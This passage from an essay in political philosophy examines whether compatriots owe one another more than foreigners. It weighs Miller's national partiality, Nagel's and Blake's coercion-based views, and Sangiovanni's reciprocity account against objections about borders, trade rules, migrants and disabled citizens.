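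Fairness raises separate conflicts. Two countries may fish the same sea, and one may have a port with high unemployment. By that country's own standards of social justice, the port's people may have a good claim to more of the catch, but the other country also has a claim to a fair share. Miller thinks such economic and environmental conflicts are real dilemmas that no simple rule of priority can settle. If international trade rules violate foreigners' rights, the first and strictest of the duties he describes applies instead.

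### Whether shared nationality matters in itself

According to McMahan, the traits that fellow nationals share are too slight to create duties between them. He cites experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. They all tended to favour others in the supposed group, though some were not overestimators. This is a problem for Miller, who takes people's feeling for their nation as evidence of its value until someone proves otherwise. If people favour members of a group this trivial, their feeling for a group is weak evidence of its value.

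Shared values look like a more promising basis for partiality than dots, but some members of any nation reject its values and many foreigners hold them. McMahan also doubts that shared values could create duties rather than permissions. Perhaps two philosophers who both prize rational argument are permitted to do each other favours, but they have no duty to. If they had such a duty, either could escape it by converting to mysticism.

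Miller answered a similar point from Holtug by saying that the shared traits only mark out the group. If what distinguished the Swedes were a love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture, it would be bizarre to pull one man out of the water before another because he shared your taste in herring. On Miller's view, you pull out your fellow Swede first because you are both committed to the same group, and you would expect him to do the same for you. This is a better reason than a shared taste, but members of any group could adopt a rule of rescuing each other first and come to rely on it, so the expectation cannot show by itself that the group deserves loyalty.

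Holtug, like Primoratz, rejects national priority in rescues. He thinks it would be obscene to ask two endangered children for their nationality first, and many people who favour public spending on fellow nationals would agree. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* explains how they can hold both views: some relationships give reasons for partiality only about certain goods or in certain settings. A trade unionist has a reason to look after her fellow members' pay when the union bargains, but not to help them refinance their mortgages. Similarly, nationality could matter when a parliament sets a budget but not in a rescue. Miller has not limited partiality in this way. In *On Nationality* he writes that if two students needed to get to hospital and he could drive only one, he should take the one from his own college. The narrower view is easier to defend, and people who hold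 it can still support national pensions.

In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka (1997) asks whether caring more about one's nation is like caring more about one's family or like favouring one's race. His answer appeals to shared history, and so avoids the trouble with dots and herring. A woman may love her husband for his kindness and wit, which other men also have, but she also loves him as the person who nursed her through an illness, and no other man did that. Hurka thinks that people who have done good together, or suffered together, have a reason to care specially about one another. Fellow nationals deal with one another far less closely than spouses do, but together they may have done much more good, for example by building a health service or keeping a democracy going for a century.

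A shared history of doing good gives the nation a value that does not depend on how its members feel. A history of doing evil together gives no such reason for partiality. The weakness of this argument is that the people who did the good are often dead. Someone who became a citizen last year did not build the health service, and neither did a child of six, but few defenders of national partiality would give them lower priority than the pensioners who did.

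McMahan's own account covers children and newcomers better. He thinks fellow nationals have two kinds of duty to one another. Because they cooperate, each owes the others a fair return. They also owe the nation gratitude for great benefits, including a language, works of art and the institutions that make a decent life possible, much as people may owe something to parents who were only average at raising them. A person who helps a fellow national out of gratitude is chiefly repaying the nation. Children and newcomers already receive these benefits, so they are acquiring the duty of gratitude too. But some of the benefits came from abroad. A Dane uses an alphabet from Rome and numerals from India, so gratitude alone would not limit her duties to Denmark.

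Even if the national relationship is valuable, that doesn't show how much a nation may spend on it. Brighouse and Swift accept that national relationships may do their members some good, but if so, they do this in every nation. A country that can pay either for its own national theatre or for a poor nation's effort to save its language therefore needs a further reason to choose the theatre. They also doubt that the case for favouring family extends to fellow nationals. Small children need particular adults who are responsible for them and love them, whereas fellow nationals mostly don't know each other. Brighouse and Swift think most of the benefits that people credit to nationality come from sharing a political community.

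### The comparison with race

Gomberg's charge that patriotism is no better than racism challenges Miller's condition about injustice. If it is wrong for a white employer to prefer white applicants because they are his own kind, it is fair to ask why an American may prefer Americans.

One reply to Gomberg is that a nationalist, unlike a racist, who thinks other people are worth less, can believe that everyone has equal worth. McMahan accepts that a nationalist can believe this, since how you should treat someone may depend on your relation to him as well as on his worth. But the reply does not answer Gomberg, because an employer who sincerely believed that all races were equal, and still kept the good jobs for whites out of fellow feeling, would be doing wrong.

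For McMahan, the racist's error is instead to use visible features such as skin colour to pick out people who supposedly have a superior character, when no race has a character that all its members share. People who love their nation for its "national character" make a similar mistake. Theirs is smaller because growing up in the same culture does make people somewhat alike, but they also learn from that culture to admire the traits they share.

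A better reply for Miller is that a nation acts together in a way that a race as such does not. Portuguese people elect a government and maintain a health service, and white people as a whole do nothing comparable. But this reply could also justify partiality among the white citizens of apartheid South Africa, who voted and fought wars together, paid for one another's schools and, on Hurka's account, might claim some shared achievements. Their solidarity was unjust because it consisted largely in keeping power and wealth from their black neighbours.

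Miller's condition rules out a group such as white South Africans only if we describe the group as it was. Described abstractly, as people who share an identity and a history, they were no more inherently unjust than Danes. The condition therefore has to apply to particular nations, and anyone defending a nation must show that its identity does not depend on subordinating anyone. One useful sign is whether outsiders can join. McMahan wants membership in nations to depend more on choice and less on birth, though he concedes that completely unregulated entry might destroy what makes a nation distinct.

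He also explains why solidarity seems acceptable among people who suffer racial discrimination. Their common fate as victims justifies it, and their race matters only because other people have mistreated them for it. If the same reasoning applies to nations, it supports partiality more strongly in a poor country that others have exploited than in the rich countries whose partiality is in dispute.

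### Citizens outside the nation

The teaching handout *Duties to nations* reports an objection that R. Child published in 2011. Some citizens do not identify with any nation, and we can hardly expect them to fulfil duties that arise from an attachment they lack. But the state expects them to pay the same taxes as everyone else.

Miller might say that these citizens are missing something valuable, as he says of people who dismiss a national identity open to them. But a man without friends is also missing something valuable, and he does not owe anybody the duties of friendship. Miller could also say that these citizens use the roads and hospitals and should pay for them. This seems right, but it is an argument about taking part in a common scheme, and would apply equally to people with no national feeling.

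The objection is more serious in the other direction. If Portuguese people owe one another pensions because they share an identity, they seem to owe less to a citizen who has lived in Lisbon all her life but feels nothing for Portugal. Pensions offices don't work this way, and hardly anyone thinks they should.

The difficulty is greater in states with several nations. Some citizens of Spain regard themselves as Catalan and not Spanish, and their taxes help pay for hospitals in Andalusia. Miller's argument explains why they should support other Catalans but does little to explain why they should support Andalusians. It might also imply that Hungarians have special duties to Hungarian speakers in Slovakia, even though those speakers vote and pay taxes there.

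A government could try to turn its citizens into one nation. For the cover of *On Nationality*, Miller chose a picture of children in Alsace in 1918 learning to think of France rather than Germany as their homeland. He thinks a national identity deliberately created this way can still have value, as long as members can debate and revise it and every section of the community has an adequate chance to contribute. If a majority simply teaches its own story to everyone's children, a minority can reasonably deny that the resulting identity gives them duties.

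Miller's argument therefore fits best where nearly all citizens share one national identity. A government that must serve all its citizens equally, whatever they feel about the nation, needs a reason to favour them that comes from citizenship itself.

### Equality at home, sufficiency abroad

Miller believes that justice within a nation requires forms of equality, while justice towards foreigners requires only that they have enough for a minimally decent life, which he defines by a list of basic human rights. Holtug objects to this difference because people do not choose their nationality, and he thinks inequalities that come from it are morally arbitrary.

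Miller answers that a feature can be called "arbitrary" either because nobody chose it or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. An actor does not choose to have blue eyes, but they are relevant if the script calls for a blue-eyed character. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a feature is irrelevant because it is unchosen. It does not show that nationality is relevant, however, and to show that Miller has to rely on the value of the national relationship.

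He also doubts that anyone could measure equality between countries, because cultures value goods differently. Measuring happiness instead gives odd results. In a 2007 Pew Research Center survey, 76 per cent of Mexicans and 65 per cent of Americans reported high life satisfaction, although average income was about four times higher in the United States. Holtug replies that multicultural countries face the same problem at home. Miller concedes that the problem is real but thinks citizens need to agree only on particular matters, such as what counts as medical need or as merit in a job applicant, which they can settle politically.

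In Holtug's most telling example, one society discovers vitamins that let people live for 400 years. It could easily share them, but it refuses on the ground that people elsewhere already have good enough lives of the usual length. Holtug thinks this refusal would be unjust, but it seems not to count as unjust on a view that requires only sufficiency.

Miller replies that the discovery would change our ideas of a normal human life, of youth and of old age. The standard of a decent life would rise everywhere, and a life of 80 years might no longer meet it. So he can condemn the refusal without objecting to inequality as such.

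The reply works because 400 years is such a long time. Suppose that the vitamins added only eight years, so people in one country usually lived to 88 and people elsewhere to 80. Nobody would need a new idea of old age, and 80 years would still be a decent span. Refusing to share the vitamins would still seem wrong if sharing them cost almost nothing. Miller could say that the refusal was mean but not unjust. If he said instead that the standard had risen by eight years, it would presumably rise again with every cheap improvement, and foreigners would have a claim to much more than he meant to give them.

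## Nagel and Blake: equality owed within a shared coercive state

Thomas Nagel and Michael Blake think that citizens owe one another a kind of equality they do not owe foreigners, because citizens live under the same coercive laws. The Spanish state taxes a Catalan who feels no tie to Spain, and imprisons him if he robs a bank, just as it would an Andalusian. Nagel and Blake think this shared coercion gives both of them a claim to equality under Spanish law, whatever they feel about each other.

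### Need and inequality

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, separated the duty to relieve need from duties about inequality. According to figures he cited, already some years old, nearly 20 per cent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15 per cent in high-income economies had an average of 75 dollars a day. He called this a humanitarian disaster whatever one thinks about justice, and held that the well-off clearly have to help in some way. That duty depends on how badly off people are, not on how far they lag behind the rich. Distributive justice concerns how people should share income, wealth and opportunity beyond the relief of need. It depends on how people's shares compare, so a society can be unjust even if nobody in it is close to starving.

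Suppose a decent life costs 15,000 euros a year. Under a country's present laws a doctor earns 100,000 and a cleaner 20,000. Under different tax and property laws they would earn 90,000 and 25,000. The cleaner has no humanitarian claim, because she can already live decently, but she may have a claim of justice to the second set of laws. For Nagel, a cleaner in the next country who also earns 20,000 has neither claim against the first country. If she earned 10,000, she would have a humanitarian claim, but only until she reached 15,000, however rich the doctors across the border became.

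Many philosophers find this arbitrary. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms of the modern debate, argued that a just society should not let the luck of birth determine people's prospects, but he applied his principles only within a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) reports critics' objection, which Holtug also makes to Miller, that nationality is a matter of luck too. Cosmopolitans, who hold that every person is an equal unit of moral concern whatever their country, often conclude that the same standard of equality should apply worldwide. On this view the division into states is an obstacle to justice, though compatriots may still have special responsibilities to one another if global institutions prevent those responsibilities from producing large injustices.

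Nagel defends what he calls the political conception, on which citizens owe one another equality because their state puts them into a relationship they have with nobody else. He denies that states are instruments for delivering an equality that people already owed one another. The duty of justice he describes is not a share of any wider duty, unlike the duty of Goodin's official, who looks after Danes as her share of what everyone owes everyone. On Nagel's view, nobody has a duty to enter the relationship in the first place, just as a man who takes on serious obligations by marrying and having children would have done nothing wrong by staying single.

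### Subjects and authors

Nagel reaches his conclusion in roughly these steps:

1. A just distribution depends on many people following the same rules for a long time, and only a sovereign with a monopoly of force can assure each of them that the others will comply.
2. A sovereign state imposes such rules on its citizens by force.
3. It does so in their name, and it expects them to uphold the rules as well as obey them.
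4. Each citizen is therefore a subject of the rules and also one of their putative authors, meaning that the law treats her as having a share in making it.
5. People in this position share responsibility for what the rules do, so each may demand a justification for inequalities that the rules allow to arise from arbitrary facts, such as a person's birth.
6. No authority imposes rules on everyone in the world in everyone's name.
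7. So citizens owe one another a justification for such inequalities, but they owe foreigners only humanitarian aid and respect for basic rights.

Nagel's argument begins with the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that there is no justice or injustice without a sovereign. Hobbes thought people wanted justice only for their own security, but Nagel thinks the claim holds even if they want it for better reasons. Someone who wants a fair pension system cannot create one by himself. He can give money to old people, but he cannot know what a fair contribution would be when nobody else is contributing. Even among people who mostly want to be fair, a few who refuse to contribute can wreck the scheme.

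The lack of a world sovereign does not by itself show that equality isn't owed across borders. A coastal village that needs a lifeboat to rescue sailors and doesn't have one should get one, rather than infer that sailors have no claim to rescue. Abizadeh's *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) distinguishes a condition that must hold before a demand of justice arises from a means of meeting that demand. If a sovereign is only a means, then the lack of a world sovereign is a reason to create one, or to find some second-best instrument. Nagel's argument requires that the sovereign give rise to the demand, and the idea of authorship is meant to show that it does.

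Nagel's remarks on authorship start from the citizen's "dual role". Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, quotes his claim that this role creates a "special presumption against arbitrary inequalities in our treatment by the system". The presumption applies to the system, not to every transaction within it. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the street without owing him equal treatment. But the law that lets her compete and keep the profits belongs to both of them, and he may ask whether that law as a whole treats him fairly.

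Authorship in this sense doesn't require consent, so Nagel avoids the trouble Locke had with tacit consent. A woman who voted against the government, or never votes, is still a putative author of its laws. Nagel can also answer the complaint about luck. If a farmer has worse soil than another in a country he has never heard of, that is bad luck, but nobody has asked him to support an arrangement that makes him poorer. Nagel objects when institutions create inequality among the people who must uphold them.

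A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why the justification has to involve equality. A member of a tennis club may demand reasons for its rules without demanding as much court time as the champion. The best reply is that a citizen, unlike a club member, cannot easily leave, and her country's laws determine what she can own, earn and inherit, while a club's rules affect little of her life. That makes a demanding standard plausible, but it doesn't show how much inequality the standard allows.

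### Blake and autonomy

In "Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy" (2001), Blake reaches a similar conclusion from the value of autonomy, by which he means people having some control over their own lives. As Abizadeh reconstructs the argument, coercion removes options a person would otherwise have and subjects her to somebody else's will. A state that coerces people must therefore justify doing so or stop.

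The state cannot stop coercing people, because they also need coercive law in order to be autonomous. Nobody could plan to open a shop if anyone might walk in and take the stock. But a person who accepts that there must be some law of property and contract may still ask why it should be this law. Several sets of laws would protect shopkeepers, and a cleaner's income would differ from one to another. Blake holds that the state can justify its coercion to her only by principles she could not reasonably reject, and that these must take account of how her share compares with other people's. Telling her that she is above the poverty line would explain why she should accept some legal system, but not why she should accept one in which a doctor earns five times as much as she does.

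The state does not enforce its property law on a foreigner abroad in the same way, so Blake thinks it does not owe him the same justification. Foreigners still matter, since autonomy is as valuable in Chad as in Denmark, and a starving person cannot lead a life of his own. But once people everywhere have the conditions for an autonomous life, Blake sees no requirement for equality between countries.

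Blake and Nagel both base their arguments on the coercive state, but in different ways. Blake applies one principle to all human beings, that coercion must be justified to the people it constrains, and compatriots are owed more because their state coerces them more. Nagel thinks joint authorship creates a new duty. The difference matters for a Brazilian who works in Lisbon on a two-year permit and cannot vote there. Portuguese law governs his wages and rent, so for Blake he has a straightforward claim to equal concern while he lives under it. Nagel has to show that Portugal also acts in the worker's name. Nagel could say that Portugal expects the worker to uphold its laws and pay for its institutions, but he would need to argue for this, whereas Blake needs only the coercion. Blake's argument therefore extends beyond citizens more easily than Nagel's, but it also gives a Portuguese emigrant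 in São Paulo a weaker claim on Portugal than his citizenship might suggest.

### Rulers who do not claim to act for anyone

If a ruler owes his subjects equality only when he claims to act in their name, he might escape the duty by making no such claim. A. J. Julius raised this objection to Nagel in "Nagel's Atlas" (2006), and Abizadeh makes a similar one. Suppose an army conquers a province and its governor announces that the new laws exist for the conquerors' benefit. He asks the inhabitants only to obey the laws, not to approve of them. On Nagel's premises, they seem to have less of a complaint about inequality than if he had falsely claimed to rule for their good.

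Abizadeh reports Nagel's answer that a colonial power does, in a sense, act in the name of the colonised, because it expects them to uphold its laws as participants and means its rule to serve their interests. The claim about interests is historically doubtful for many colonies. Abizadeh adds that broadening the authorship condition cannot remove the problem. Either some rulers use pure force and fall outside the condition, so the worst tyrants escape the charge of distributive injustice, or every ruler falls within it, and the condition adds nothing beyond coercion.

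Nagel can fairly criticise a tyrant, because murder and enslavement violate basic rights that people have whether or not they share a state. But a governor might run honest courts, feed everyone and torture nobody, while reserving the best land for settlers. Although he would violate no one's basic rights, the inhabitants could surely complain of injustice, because the system makes them second-class in their own province. Nagel can explain their complaint only if their authorship of the system does not depend on what the governor says about his own rule.

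A better version of the argument would depend on what the governor demands. If the inhabitants pay his taxes, staff his offices and repair his roads, they are sustaining the system, and he cannot cancel their claim by telling them he doesn't care what they think. This preserves much of Nagel's argument, but it bases the claim on people's contributions rather than on the use of force, which Andrea Sangiovanni thinks is the right basis. It also does not cover people whom the regime only shuts out and asks nothing of.

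### Borders

Abizadeh argues that states constantly coerce foreigners by using force to keep them out, so Blake's principle should extend concern about relative shares to them. He grants the principle for the sake of argument but disputes the claim that states coerce only their own residents.

Blake foresaw the objection and replied that "each form of coercion requires a distinct form of justification". On his view, excluding a would-be immigrant differs from governing a member, so the state owes the immigrant a different justification. This seems right, since a parking fine and a prison sentence both need justifying, but not by the same considerations. But Blake still has to identify the feature of domestic coercion that makes equality a requirement and show that border coercion lacks it.

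Abizadeh considers what might set domestic coercion apart from border controls. One candidate is that domestic law deeply affects people's prospects, but border controls do too, which is why some migrants sell everything they own and risk their lives to get past them. Another is that domestic coercion operates through a legal system, while border officials have had wide discretion. Relying on this difference would reward states for coercing foreigners lawlessly, a defect Nagel's argument also has. Blake's most promising candidate is private law, the rules of property, contract and liability for injury, which fix the terms on which people produce and exchange things. Abizadeh replies that border controls fix some of these terms as well, because they determine whether a Honduran may sell her labour in Texas or only in Honduras, and this affects wages in both places.

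Nagel answers more directly that a state enforces its immigration laws against foreigners but doesn't make those laws in their name or ask them to support the laws, so it doesn't have to justify to them why it hasn't counted their interests equally with its citizens'. It must still respect their human rights. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, calls his response "particularly implausible", presumably because it is hard to see why a state should owe a person less because it asks only that she stay away. A bouncer who throws someone out of a bar doesn't ask for her support either, but she can still demand a reason.

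Even so, the objection may not establish global equality. Portuguese law sets nearly all the terms on which the cleaner in Lisbon lives. It denies a woman in Lagos one option, perhaps a very valuable one, while Nigerian law sets most of the other terms of her life. This suggests that Portugal owes her a justification that gives serious weight to her loss, which may be large if she would earn five times as much in Portugal. It could provide one by, for instance, admitting more people or giving better reasons for its limits. It's less clear that Portugal must keep comparing her income with a Lisbon cleaner's for as long as it keeps its border.

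One can also reject strict border controls without believing in global equality. In *States Without Borders*, Niño Arnaiz accepts that the state is the primary site of justice but argues that this gives it no right to exclude people. Once admitted, migrants come under a state's laws and acquire the same claims as its other residents, so a government could avoid owing them equality by refusing them entry. Nagel's conception seems to allow this, since he thinks people may try to avoid entering the relationships that create duties of justice.

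### Trade rules and the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a body of states that sets trade rules for most of the world and settles disputes about them. Its rules on patents affect what a patient in Thailand pays for medicine. In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), Cohen and Sabel (2006) challenged Nagel's claim that global justice has to wait for a global state. They point out that staying out of the WTO is hardly a real option for most countries, so its rules reach people directly enough to raise questions of justice. The duties that follow may fall between humanitarian aid and full equality. Rule-makers might have to give weight to the interests of everyone affected and answer to them for the results, without having to equalise incomes.

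Nagel replies that individuals do not directly authorise international institutions, and that these institutions do not exercise sovereign power in the name of a world citizenry. States bargain over trade rules for their own advantage, and each government is accountable to its own people for the result. On this account, the Thai patient should take her complaint about patents to the Thai government.

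Nagel's answer is reasonable if Thailand could have refused. If refusing would have meant losing access to its main export markets, the Thai government can truthfully tell the patient that it had little choice, and she has no one else to ask. His answer is also open to the same criticism as his account of borders, since the members of an institution can always keep it free of duties of justice by never letting it claim to act for individuals. Cohen and Sabel's position seems stronger here than a demand for worldwide equality, because a body that sets patent terms but collects no taxes has a limited effect on people's shares, and a limited duty would suit it.

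Valentini tries to develop a theory of this middle ground. She accepts that principles of justice serve to justify coercion, but she thinks Nagel and Blake look for coercion only where there is something like a state. She distinguishes interactional coercion, which one agent exercises over another, as in an invasion, from systemic coercion, which works through rules that enough agents support. A coffee grower in Ethiopia may suffer systemic coercion if trade rules leave her with few buyers and poor terms, even though nobody has ordered her to do anything. Valentini concludes that principles of non-interference should govern how states treat each other, and that principles of socio-economic justice should govern the global economic system.

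Blake could reply that coercion subjects one person to the will of another, so a system whose effects nobody chose does not coerce the coffee grower, however much it harms her. Valentini thinks this notion is too narrow to capture the constraints on freedom that need justifying, and the trade case supports her, because people negotiated the rules and could change them. Still, a wider notion needs a limit. Millions of people sustain the use of English in business, which also closes off jobs to Hungarians who don't speak it, but few would say that English speakers are coercing them.

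Nagel expected global justice, if it comes at all, to develop as he thought it had within states, where power came first and justice later. Kings built centralised governments by force, and their subjects then demanded rights and a fairer share. Similarly, he thought, effective but illegitimate global powers would have to exist before anyone could insist that they be just. One might doubt this prediction, since some international bodies, such as the European Union, began with treaties between democracies. It also fits poorly with the rest of his view. If no one has a duty to create shared institutions, the rich countries that would have to give up most under a just global authority may resist creating one, and on the political conception they do no injustice by resisting.

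### Which claim comes first

Suppose all the objections fail and only fellow citizens owe one another equality. A government has 5,000 euros a year to spend. It can raise a cleaner's income at home from 20,000 to 25,000, as justice requires, or a cleaner's income abroad from 10,000 to 15,000, as humanity requires. Nagel and Blake explain why only the first cleaner has a claim to more than a decent minimum, but it doesn't follow that the government should help that cleaner before the second reaches the minimum.

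If anything, Nagel's own remarks point the other way. He describes global inequality as a philosophically harder question than humanitarian duty, but a morally less urgent one. It would be odd for him to hold that a person's claim to escape destitution must wait until people who are already comfortable have become more equal. Someone could reply that citizens' claims come first because the state forces them to pay, and it would be unfair to spend the taxes of a cleaner at home on strangers while the law still treats her unjustly. This is a good reason not to make her pay for the aid, but the government can tax the doctor instead.

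To show that citizens may put one another first, we need a further argument about what officials may do for the people they serve, a subject Nagel discussed separately in his work on public office. A government that spends large sums on reducing inequality at home, and almost nothing on people abroad who lack food or medicine, cannot use his theory of justice to defend itself. A government that has met its humanitarian duties has a better case, because the theory then gives it a reason to keep raising its poorest citizens' incomes and no equivalent reason to raise those of foreigners who already have enough.

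## Reciprocity among people who sustain the same institutions

Sangiovanni first argued in "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007) that a state's citizens and residents owe one another equality because together they sustain its institutions. He thinks the state's power to force them to do so is irrelevant. Similarly, the people of a conquered province seem to have a claim on their governor because they pay his taxes and repair his roads, however he justifies ruling them.

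### A state that can no longer use force

Sangiovanni tests Blake's view by imagining a just state in which a terrorist attack disables, for several years, the police, the army and anyone who might replace them. Crime rises, but most people go on obeying the law, partly out of solidarity, and everyone knows that most others will too. The legislature still meets, people still make contracts and wills, and the state still provides its usual services. Then some rich citizens start a campaign against the steeply progressive taxes. They expect everyone else to go on paying. Their only argument is that they owed the poor an equal society because the state coerced everybody, and it no longer does.

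This seems a bad argument, and even Blake accepts that equality would still be required. Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, answers the replies Blake made in his book *Justice and Foreign Policy*. Blake doubted that there could be a society whose members obeyed the law without being forced to. That hardly matters in a thought experiment, and most people already obey most laws for reasons other than fear of punishment. Blake also suggested that a subtler threat would remain, because people who broke the law might lose its protection. Sangiovanni therefore changes the example so that everybody knows that people who stop paying their taxes will face no penalty and keep all their rights, but people pay anyway because they think it fair. The rich campaigners' argument is no better in this version.

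The example is a stronger objection to Blake than to Nagel. The disarmed state still makes laws in everyone's name and asks everyone to uphold them, so its citizens are still putative authors of those laws. Nagel would have to admit that solidarity can sometimes replace a sovereign's force, but he could still say that joint authors owe one another a justification for inequality.

Sangiovanni also argues that the interests of people who are not coerced can justify coercing others. Suppose I threaten to break your arm unless you give me your car, because I need it to rescue ten drowning people. Their interests justify the threat, though nobody has threatened them. Similarly, Portugal could tell a taxpayer in Lisbon that her money will save lives in Chad, and that might be a good enough reason to make her pay. That Portugal coerces only people in Portugal does not show that only their interests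 count in justifying the coercion. Blake therefore needs a separate reason for considering only them.

### A fair return

As Heaney (2016) explains in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, Sangiovanni argues that people need certain collective goods, such as protection from violence, a regulated market and secure property, to form a plan of life and act on it. These goods exist only because a great many people pay taxes, obey the law and take part in public life. Sangiovanni holds that "others are owed a fair return for what they have given you", and that among people who provide one another with these goods, a fair return means some form of equality.

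A surgeon in Lisbon who earns 100,000 euros a year, however talented and hardworking, could not have trained without schools and hospitals, and she could not keep her savings if her neighbours didn't respect her property. A cleaner who pays his taxes and doesn't steal has helped to provide all of this. Sangiovanni thinks the point holds even in a nightwatchman state, which provides only police, courts and an army. He argues that the rich there could not become or stay rich unless the poor also upheld the law, so paying for the police is not a fair return.

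On this view, contributing slightly less does not reduce what a person can claim. Bost (2025), in *Justice in a Globalized World*, a bachelor's thesis that surveys the debate, reports Christian Barry and Laura Valentini's objection that merely obeying the law contributes too little to give someone a claim on the earnings of people who work hard. Göran Duus-Otterström argues instead that returns should be proportional, so that people who contribute less receive less.

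Sangiovanni can reply that market earnings don't measure what a person has independently contributed, since they depend on institutions that everyone upholds. This is a good answer to a surgeon who says her salary proves that she contributes five times as much as the cleaner, but it doesn't show that their incomes should be more equal. Suppose that ten households maintain a private road, and one of them uses it for a haulage business that earns 200,000 euros a year. The haulier should perhaps pay more for repairs, but it isn't obvious that he should share his profits until all ten households are about equally well off. Sangiovanni could say that a legal system is different because, unlike a road, it determines what anyone may own. That is plausible, but then the claim is large because the law influences everybody's share, and contribution explains only who has a claim.

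### Klosko's version

Klosko's *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State* (2009) makes a similar argument, which he drafted before Sangiovanni's article appeared. But he thinks Sangiovanni does not adequately explain why cooperation requires redistribution. He argues that even the poorest people have reason to support a state that protects them from violence, so the state does not need to offer them equality to justify its demands.

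Klosko tries to fill the gap with political rights. People need protection from crime, invasion and disease, and a state can provide it only if nearly everyone cooperates, so it may require them to. But a state can protect people in many ways, such as by conscripting soldiers or paying volunteers, and reasonable people will disagree about which is better. Since people are moral equals, everyone who has to contribute should have an equal say and be able to use it. A worker who spends 16 hours a day in a factory may have the right to vote, but he has no time to learn what he is voting about. The state should therefore make sure its poorer citizens have enough money, education and free time to take part in politics. This is a reason to spend money on them that does not apply to people abroad.

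It is also a reason to spend less than Sangiovanni would. Klosko doesn't insist on equal incomes, because limits on campaign spending can also stop the rich from dominating politics. If the cleaner can live on his wages, reads the news and has his evenings free, this part of the argument may give him no claim to a larger income.

Klosko also argues from fairness. He thinks people have a duty to support a scheme that provides essential goods only if it distributes its benefits and burdens fairly, and that they should decide what counts as fair by a fair vote. He expects them to choose a demanding standard, but a majority could vote for a low one, and the cleaner would then gain little.

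He also applies the standard only to the part of the economy that depends on general cooperation, leaving out whatever comes from individual effort. He admits that separating the two is very hard, and it may be impossible. A songwriter would earn nothing if she wrote no songs and very little if nobody respected copyright, so it makes no sense to ask which part of her income comes from the songs.

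### Guest workers and people who cannot contribute

Goodin had already objected that the idea of the state as a mutual-benefit society does not match who its members are. Guest workers do useful jobs and pay taxes, but states often refuse to make them citizens. Some severely disabled citizens may never contribute as much as they receive, but taking away their citizenship would be monstrous. Goodin concluded that nationality matters morally because of some further feature, which some citizens lack and some foreigners have.

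Guest workers pose little problem for Sangiovanni, because he counts residents as well as citizens. He can say that states which deny these workers a fair return treat them unjustly. A Brazilian who works in Lisbon on a two-year permit helps to sustain Portuguese institutions in the same way as his Portuguese neighbours.

A further question is whether he should be able to become a citizen. Barry and Ferracioli, in *On the Rights of Temporary Migrants*, argue that a temporary work programme can be permissible without offering permanent residency or citizenship, as long as it gives workers essential protections. Sangiovanni might agree, if Portugal could give the Brazilian a fair return in other ways, such as good wages, health care and a pension he can take home. Klosko's view is that everyone who has to contribute should have an equal say, which apparently has the more radical implication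 that the Brazilian should be able to vote in Portugal while he works there.

A harder case for Sangiovanni is a tourist who spends a week in Lisbon, obeys the law and pays tax on her meals. If even a small contribution gives a person an equal claim, she seems to have one. If a week is too little, then the size of a contribution matters, and he has to explain why it doesn't matter among citizens. His best answer is probably that the tourist's plan of life does not depend on Portuguese institutions, and that a fair return for a week's contribution is a week's protection. He would then be counting how long people take part in a scheme but not how much they contribute.

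Sangiovanni can partly answer Goodin's objection in the case of disabled citizens. The objection is about net contributions, but on Sangiovanni's view a person can cost the state more than she pays and still be a contributor. Someone in a wheelchair who has never had a job may still obey the law, pay taxes on what she buys and support the norms that others rely on. If her city builds only stairs, or employers insist on hours she cannot work, they deny her a fair return. According to Heaney, Sangiovanni uses the disability rights movement as an example of a demand for reciprocity.

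But some people cannot contribute at all. Klosko thinks that his argument would exclude a small number of people, whom another principle might cover. Sangiovanni accepts that reciprocity gives people who cannot contribute no claim to equality, but says that we have other duties of justice to them because of their moral worth as human beings. A man in Lagos has the same moral worth. If a man in Lisbon has had severe brain damage since birth, Sangiovanni's argument therefore seems to give him no stronger claim on Portugal than the man in Lagos has, and few people would accept this.

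One possible reply is that his parents contributed, and that part of a fair return to them is the assurance that Portugal will look after their son. This seems right, but it does not cover an abandoned baby whose parents nobody can identify. Bost suggests instead that severely disabled people contribute by giving emotional support to those who love them, and by needing care, which creates jobs and relationships. But if needing care counts as a contribution, everybody in the world contributes to something. She ends by basing claims on equal membership, which in effect gives up the idea that claims depend on contribution.

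Goodin's own model deals with this case better. The abandoned baby is Portugal's responsibility because every child needs a protector and Portugal is the state assigned to protect him.

### Whether reciprocity stops at the border

Sangiovanni thinks only states provide the goods that matter. International bodies rely on states for money and enforcement, and he says the global order lacks the means to sustain "any kind of society at all". Even the European Union has a much smaller budget than its member states, and no army or police force of its own. He accepts that sharing EU institutions creates some distributive duties, but weaker ones than people have within a state.

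Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but denies that this kind of cooperation happens only within states. He imagines Alan, who lives in a rich country and owns a mine in a poor one. Bernardo works in the mine for low wages, and the poor country has no minimum wage and few safety rules. Alan lives partly on the profits, and the tax he pays on them at home helps fund his country's institutions. Heaney compares Bernardo with the poor citizens of the nightwatchman state, who also help support a rich person's way of life without getting a fair return. As evidence that such relationships are common, he cites the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that people outside Africa own about 20 per cent of the continent's capital, and perhaps half of its manufacturing capital.

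Even if Alan, who pays the taxes, gets the credit for the money Bernardo makes him, Bernardo and his neighbours also respect Alan's ownership of the mine. Sangiovanni counts respect for property law as a contribution when poor citizens show it. He also can't easily dismiss Bernardo's contribution as tiny, since he does not reduce citizens' claims when they contribute less. Still, Bernardo is connected to Alan and his mine, and has little to do with the schools and courts of Alan's country. Heaney concludes only that governments should tax investments like Alan's and use the proceeds to secure more equal relations with people like Bernardo.

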